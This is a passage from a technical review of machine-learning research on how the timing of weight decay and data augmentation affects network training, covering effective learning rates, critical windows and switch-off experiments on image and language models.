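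The final norm of the weights did not explain the differences in accuracy. A network trained with weight decay in epochs 0–50 ended with larger weights than one with weight decay in epochs 25–75, but was more accurate.

The effective learning rate η/‖w‖² correlated more strongly with test accuracy. The correlation was 0.96 for its average over the first 100 epochs and 0.85 for the last 100. Both figures are high, so the comparison alone is weak evidence that the early rate matters more. The window runs give stronger evidence. The network with decay in epochs 0–50 had a lower effective learning rate than the later-window networks for most of training, yet it reached higher test accuracy. A high effective rate therefore seems to help mainly early in training.

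They also measured the Fisher information, which describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Its trace is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions, and it approximates the curvature of the loss. Across ResNet-18 networks that all fitted the training set perfectly, the trace's peak value during training had a correlation of 0.92 with test accuracy. Its final value, which is the relevant one for theories of flat minima, had a correlation of 0.29, too weak to distinguish from chance. Weight decay raised the Fisher information, and networks with higher peaks generalized better, the opposite of what we would expect if flatter solutions simply generalized better.

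However, the peak may just reflect the effective learning rate. The gradient of a scale-invariant layer is proportional to 1/‖w‖, so halving its weights multiplies its part of the trace by four without changing what the network computes. Weight decay keeps the weights small early in training, which raises both the trace and the effective learning rate. The correlation therefore doesn't show that passing through a highly curved region is itself useful.

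### A linear model with lasting effects and no critical period

Even in a convex problem, the early part of training can have a lasting effect if the final objective has more than one minimum. Overparameterized linear regression without a penalty has infinitely many. The calculation below, an illustration worked out for this report and not taken from the literature, shows how far such a model can reproduce the results of Golatkar and colleagues.

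As in Hanin and Sun's analysis of fading augmentation, the data gradient never changes the component of the weights that is orthogonal to every training input. Only weight decay shrinks it, and after many steps its size is

(starting size) × exp(−Σηλ)

where the sum runs over the steps with weight decay on. When decay stops, nothing pushes the component back, so it stays small for the rest of training.

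In the three-weight model from the discussion of grokking, the weights (3, −1, 1) fit the single training example perfectly, but for the inputs 5, 1 and 2 they predict 16 instead of the correct sum, 8. The excess comes from the leftover component (2, −2, 0). If weight decay runs until Σηλ = 1 and then stops, the leftover shrinks to 37% of its original size and the prediction falls to 10.9, where it stays during further training without decay.

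In this model, temporary weight decay permanently improves the solution, and removing it late does almost no harm. But there is no critical period, because only the total amount of decay matters, not when it is applied. The model also weakens the test by removal, because the benefit comes entirely from the penalty's preference for small weights, as the landscape account says, yet remains after the penalty is removed. Checking whether the weights move after removal does not settle the question either, because they can move in the directions that affect the training loss while the leftover component stays where it is.

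### How much decay each schedule applied

Because the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, decay in different epochs of the original experiments had very different strengths. One epoch has 391 steps, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies the total effect of each step's penalty by ten. At epoch e, weight decay therefore adds

10 × 391 × 0.0005 × 0.1 × 0.97ᵉ ≈ 0.2 × 0.97ᵉ

to the sum. The linear model then gives the following, next to the results for ResNet-18:

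| Epochs with weight decay | Σηλ, with momentum | Leftover component that remains | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 1.92 points gained |
| 25–75 | 2.4 | 9% | 1.39 points gained |
| 50–100 | 1.1 | 33% | 0.24 points gained |
| 50–200 | 1.4 | 25% | About 7% error, against 5% with decay throughout |
| 150–250 | 0.06 | 94% | No benefit |

In the last row, decay that starts at epoch 150 shrinks the leftover by about 6%. It therefore did nearly nothing, and its failure doesn't show whether the network had passed a critical period. The removal result is almost as uninformative. Over 200 epochs the sum is 6.5, and only 0.3 of that comes after epoch 100, so a network that loses weight decay at epoch 100 has already had 95% of it.

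The result for epoch 50 is harder to reconcile with the linear model. In that model, a sum of 1.4 should cut the leftover component to a quarter and the squared error it causes to about 6%. That should recover most of the benefit, but the network recovered almost none. The window from epoch 50 to 100 should remove 89% of that squared error, yet it produced only an eighth of the gain from the first window. The linear model misses something that happens early in a deep network's training.

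One possible explanation is the effective learning rate. At equilibrium, the angle the weights turn per step is proportional to √(ηλ). By epoch 50, η has fallen to 22% of its starting value, so weight decay that begins then can raise the angle to only about 47% of its equilibrium value at the initial learning rate, however long it runs. If the benefit comes from large early steps, weight decay that starts late cannot produce it.

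Still, the measured gains rise with the sum in every window, so a sharper relationship between the amount of decay and accuracy could also produce them. A cleaner test would give each window the same sum, which would require a λ about 4.6 times as large, or 0.0023, in the window at epoch 50 to match the one at epoch 0.

The other schedules in the study do not separate the timing of weight decay from its amount. All-CNN was trained with half the learning rate and twice the λ, which gives the same products, and the schedule with tenfold drops also concentrates the decay in the early epochs. Golatkar and colleagues tried the obvious control, a constant learning rate (η = 0.001), but the test error was almost twice as high as with the other schedules, and they call the result inconclusive. The sum also reaches only 0.4 over that whole run, as much as in two epochs at the original starting rate,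 so decay could have had little effect at any time.

### Reproducing the effect by rescaling weights

Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, repeated the experiment with the same hyperparameters and added a DenseNet-121 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. They compared using weight decay only in the first 50 epochs with using it only in the remaining epochs. Decay in the first 50 epochs alone again matched decay throughout training.

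They attribute this to how the weight norm changes over time. Without decay, the norm grows mostly at the start. Early decay prevents this growth, and the norm stays low for the rest of training even after decay is turned off, which keeps the steps large relative to the weights. A network that starts decay at epoch 50 already has large weights and needs many epochs to shrink them.

To test this, they trained networks without weight decay and rescaled the weights after every epoch to match the norms recorded under each schedule. The rescaled networks roughly reproduced the accuracy of the originals, including the difference between early and late decay. This is more direct evidence than a correlation because the experiment changes only the norm. Since nearly all the layers had batch normalization, changing the norm mainly changes the effective step size, so the timing effect in these networks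 comes mostly from the step size rather than from the penalty itself.

Bjorck and colleagues also compared measures of sharpness. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and two other common measures gave wrong or inconsistent rankings, and one of them made networks without decay look flat. All three depend on the scale of the weights. For a fourth measure, they multiplied each weight by 1 + γδ, where δ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and γ is around 0.1, and recorded how much the loss rose. By this relative measure, the networks that generalized worse were consistently sharper. A link between flatness and accuracy is therefore compatible with the timing experiments, but this result does not show that flatness causes the gain.

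### Timing at a constant learning rate

*Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* used a control that the image experiments lacked. It kept the learning rate at 0.01 for the first 90% of language model pretraining, so a decay window of a given length and λ applies the same total shrinkage wherever it falls within that period.

The timing of weight decay still mattered. In a 162-million-parameter model, applying decay with λ = 0.3 for 10% of training lowered the final loss by 0.018 when the window opened at the start and by 0.024 when it opened at 20% of training, but raised it by 0.006 when it opened at 60%. Early windows also lowered the loss in models with 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, while the window at 60% raised it. The effect of decay therefore doesn't depend only on the sum Σηλ. The benefit also wasn't greatest at the very start of training, since the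 window at 20% lowered the loss more than the one at the start.

The amount of decay was not a sufficient summary for windows that all began at the start, either. Among three schedules with the same total shrinkage, the gain more than doubled as the window grew from 700 to 3,564 steps and the decay became correspondingly weaker. At a fixed λ of 0.3, longer windows helped only up to a point. These are the changes in final loss:

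| Model | First 10% | First 20% | First 50% | First 75% | All of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 162M | −0.018 | −0.030 | −0.037 | −0.014 | +0.028 |
| 405M | −0.025 | −0.035 | −0.028 | +0.011 | +0.088 |

#### A benefit that appears after the decay ends

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, weight decay with λ = 0.15 ran for the first 44% of training. When it stopped, the loss was 0.26 higher than in a model trained without decay. The model trained with decay gradually caught up, overtook the other at 73% of training and finished with a loss 0.028 lower.

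The effect of weight decay persists after removal because the weights stay smaller. When decay was removed, the weight norms were 12–16% of those in the model trained without it, and at the end of training they were still only 60–66%. With Muon, the length of an update depends little on the gradient, so smaller weights get larger relative updates. Restoring the norms when decay was removed eliminated most of the gain in the 162M and 405M models.

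The researchers also recorded how far each step turned the weights, with and without early decay, and replayed these relative steps in networks with fixed norms. The steps from the decayed run lowered the final loss by 0.022, slightly more than the 0.017 difference between the original runs. Most of this improvement came from the steps after the window. Using the undecayed steps during the window and the decayed steps afterwards still lowered the loss by 0.018. Replaying the decayed steps only during the window and then returning to ordinary Muon lowered it by 0.0003.

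This explains how temporary decay can have a lasting effect without assuming that the network enters a special region of weight space early, because the effect persists through the norm. But it doesn't explain why late windows hurt. They may hurt partly because recovery takes time. After decay ended, the 1.4B model needed about 8,100 steps, or 29% of its training, to overtake the undecayed one, and a window that closes at 70% leaves only 30%. However, the window at 60% still did harm when 405M models were compared the same number of steps after decay was removed. That comparison is imperfect because its later steps fell in the final phase of training, when the learning rate was dropping.

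Larger relative steps are not always better. Continuing with λ = 0.1 after the window kept the steps larger but cut the gain from 0.017 to 0.007. Most settings had a single run. With AdamW instead of Muon, early decay helped the 162M model but not the 405M one. These experiments measure the loss of a model that sees each text once, so they concern how effectively training proceeds, whereas the image experiments concerned which of the possible perfect fits training reaches.

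### A critical window in small transformers

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) found a sharper timing effect, using a task that clearly separates learning a rule from memorizing. The input is one of 16 symbols followed by two instructions. Each of the eight instructions stands for a fixed random reshuffling of the symbols, and the network has to apply the two reshufflings in order. It trains on 45 of the 64 possible pairs of instructions and is tested on the other 19. A network that has memorized the training pairs fails on these, while one that has learned each instruction separately can combine them.

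Two-layer transformers trained with AdamW for 20,000 steps gave these test accuracies, where 1 is perfect:

| Weight decay | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| Steps 0–5,000 | 0.15 |
| Steps 100–5,100 | 0.61 |
| Steps 400–5,400 | 0.93 |
| Steps 5,000–10,000 | 0.93 |
| Steps 15,000–20,000 | 0.74 |
| Throughout, at a quarter of the strength | 0.91 |

The coefficient λ was 0.004 in the windows and 0.001 when decay was applied throughout training, so the sum of λ over all steps was the same. A single window in the middle of training matched constant decay, and the earliest window did not help. This is nearly the reverse of the image results, where the earliest window was best.

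#### Why the first window fails

The paper argues that very early weight decay has no effect. Memorization develops faster than the general rule, but until it has developed, decay shrinks the parts of the network responsible for each in equal proportion. The paper predicts that decay can selectively suppress memorization only from about step 200–500 onwards.

The effect of shifting the window is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The window from step 0 to 5,000 contains almost all of the window from 400 to 5,400, which works. If early decay simply had no effect, the first window should have worked nearly as well. Decay in the first few hundred steps must therefore do harm, which starting slightly later avoids.

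Over-regularization is a plausible cause. In the paper's runs with constant decay at this initial weight scale, λ of 0.003 or more lowered accuracy to the level of memorizing networks, and the windows used 0.004. Decay this strong from the first step may keep the network from learning much. When decay stops at step 5,000, the network would then be training almost from scratch without it, and would end up memorizing, with the same accuracy of 0.15. Training for a few hundred steps before decay starts might let the network learn something that survives. Measuring training accuracy during the window would test this explanation.

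#### A problem with the strength of the decay

The printed update rule raises a further doubt. It subtracts ηλ times the weights at each step, with η = 0.003. Over 5,000 steps at λ = 0.004, the sum is

5,000 × 0.003 × 0.004 = 0.06

so decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 6%. It is hard to believe that this moves accuracy from 0.15 to 0.93, or that the same 6% does nothing at all if it begins 400 steps earlier. The code may have left out the factor η. The weights would then shrink by 0.4% per step and lose most of their starting values within about 250 steps, which is the same scale as the sharp boundary in the table.

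A second set of runs used SGD with η = 0.1, so even the printed rule gives a sum of 2, which would shrink the weights by 86% without gradients. The middle window reached 0.99 and the early one 0.32. Constant decay reached only 0.52, which suggests that decay can go on too long as well as start too early. So the middle window's advantage doesn't depend on the doubtful step in the AdamW runs, though the exact strength of decay behind the main table remains unclear.

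The late edge of the window is also less certain than the theory implies. The theory predicts that decay fails once memorization sets in, which the paper places at 12,000–15,000 steps. But the paper's formula and constants give a point beyond 23,000 steps, after the end of training. The last window's accuracy of 0.74 fits the later estimate better.

#### How general the window is

In four-layer networks, middle windows reached about 0.50 on average, compared with 0.10 for the early window and 0.15 for constant decay. The runs varied widely, and some failed completely. With a well-placed window, all 12 runs generalized when the weights started at the largest scale tested, but only 8 of 12 did at the smallest.

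The critical window did not appear in grokking on modular addition, where constant decay led to faster generalization than decay applied only between 10% and 60% of training. Some of the delay under the limited schedule follows from its design. The window was also absent on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The small transformers never produced a fully correct answer on its test set under any schedule, so there was no good solution that better timing could favor. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* concludes that the effect needs a task on which the network can reach both the memorizing and the general solution.

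### Early or late augmentation

For augmentation, the evidence that early epochs are decisive is weaker, and one careful comparison found that later epochs mattered more. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Auto-Augment via Augmentation-Wise Weight Sharing*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs with AutoAugment, a set of strong image distortions chosen by automatic search. They applied it during the first or last N epochs, for many values of N, and repeated each run eight times. For the same number of augmented epochs, late augmentation was always better than early augmentation.

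They used this finding to reduce the computation needed to search for new augmentations. They trained one network for 200 epochs with randomly chosen distortions, then rated each candidate policy by training from that network for only 10 more epochs. The ratings correlated strongly with the accuracy of networks trained fully with each policy, which would be unlikely if the early epochs had already fixed the effect of augmentation.

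Augmentation may differ from weight decay because the two act differently on a network that has already fitted its training set. Late weight decay acts through the product ηλ, which is small once the learning rate has fallen. Late augmentation presents images that the network has not yet fitted, which immediately raises the loss and produces new gradients. In the feature-learning model of Shen and colleagues, a network stops learning once its gradients vanish, and augmented copies of the images would restore them. If augmentation is used only early in training, the network can also memorize the original images during the remaining epochs.

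#### Gains from switching augmentation off

Stopping augmentation before training ends can, however, improve accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained a small Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each of their augmentations and switched to ordinary images at various points. For many augmentations, the best switching point gave a higher final accuracy than augmenting throughout, and accuracy often jumped soon after the switch. Turning off the L2 penalty partway through training gave a similar jump.

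Some of the gains came from augmentations that hurt accuracy if used throughout training. Turning every training image upside down lowers test accuracy by almost 50%, because the test images are upright. But when the images were inverted for only the first third of training, the network finished above the baseline trained on ordinary images. Both networks ended on the same unaugmented objective, so the gain must come from what the first network had learned earlier. This is a clear effect of the training path, though that network had also seen two versions of every image, while the baseline had seen one.

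Mirroring shows the role of variety more clearly. A network trained only on mirrored images and then switched to the originals at the right time did better than one trained on a random mixture of both throughout. At the switch, the original images were new to the network, which had already learned from their mirror images.

The researchers chose the best switching point for each augmentation after seeing the final accuracies, which on ImageNet were measured on the test set. Picking the best of several noisy results overstates the gain on average. Some augmentations also lost accuracy at every switching point. The simplest explanation for the gains, that the network recovers from training on unrealistic images, can't be the only one, because the gain varied among augmentations with the same affinity (how little an augmentation confuses a network trained on ordinary images). But for many harmful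 augmentations, the switch only brought accuracy back to the baseline, which fits that explanation.

The gains from switching augmentation off also do not contradict Tian and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps more late in training than early. They compared early with late augmentation for equal numbers of epochs, whereas the switch-off experiments compared stopping augmentation at the best moment with never stopping it. A network could benefit from augmentation through most of training and still gain from a short final stretch on realistic images.

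#### Detecting the end of a critical period

Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tried to find the end of the critical period while training was still under way. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, starting with three randomly augmented copies of every image per epoch and switching to one copy at a different epoch in each of 200 runs. Using three copies throughout gave about one percentage point more accuracy than using one copy throughout. Switching at epoch 24 gave most of that gain, and switching later gave small further gains only after about epoch 60.

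To locate this point in a single run, they measured the cosine distance between the current and initial weights, which shows how far the weights have turned. The distance grows quickly and then levels off, and they placed the end of the critical period where its slope drops below a fixed threshold. In the ResNet-32 run, that was also epoch 24. This fits the step-size account reasonably well, since the weights turn fastest while the effective learning rate is high.

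The experiment is weaker evidence about augmentation than its framing suggests. Random flips, crops, rotations and translations stayed on throughout, so the network never trained on fixed images. The cut also removed two-thirds of the gradient steps in every later epoch. The runs show that extra steps on fresh copies help more early in training than late. Applying the method to a ResNet-50 reduced training time by 49% to 66%. Accuracy changed by about a point or less on four datasets but fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100.

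In another experiment, Fukase and colleagues trained on only 1% of the images after the critical period. Restoring the full augmented dataset for the last of the 200 epochs raised accuracy by up to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 11 points on CIFAR-100. So a single epoch on the full dataset, long after the supposed critical period, can still make a large difference to a network short of data.
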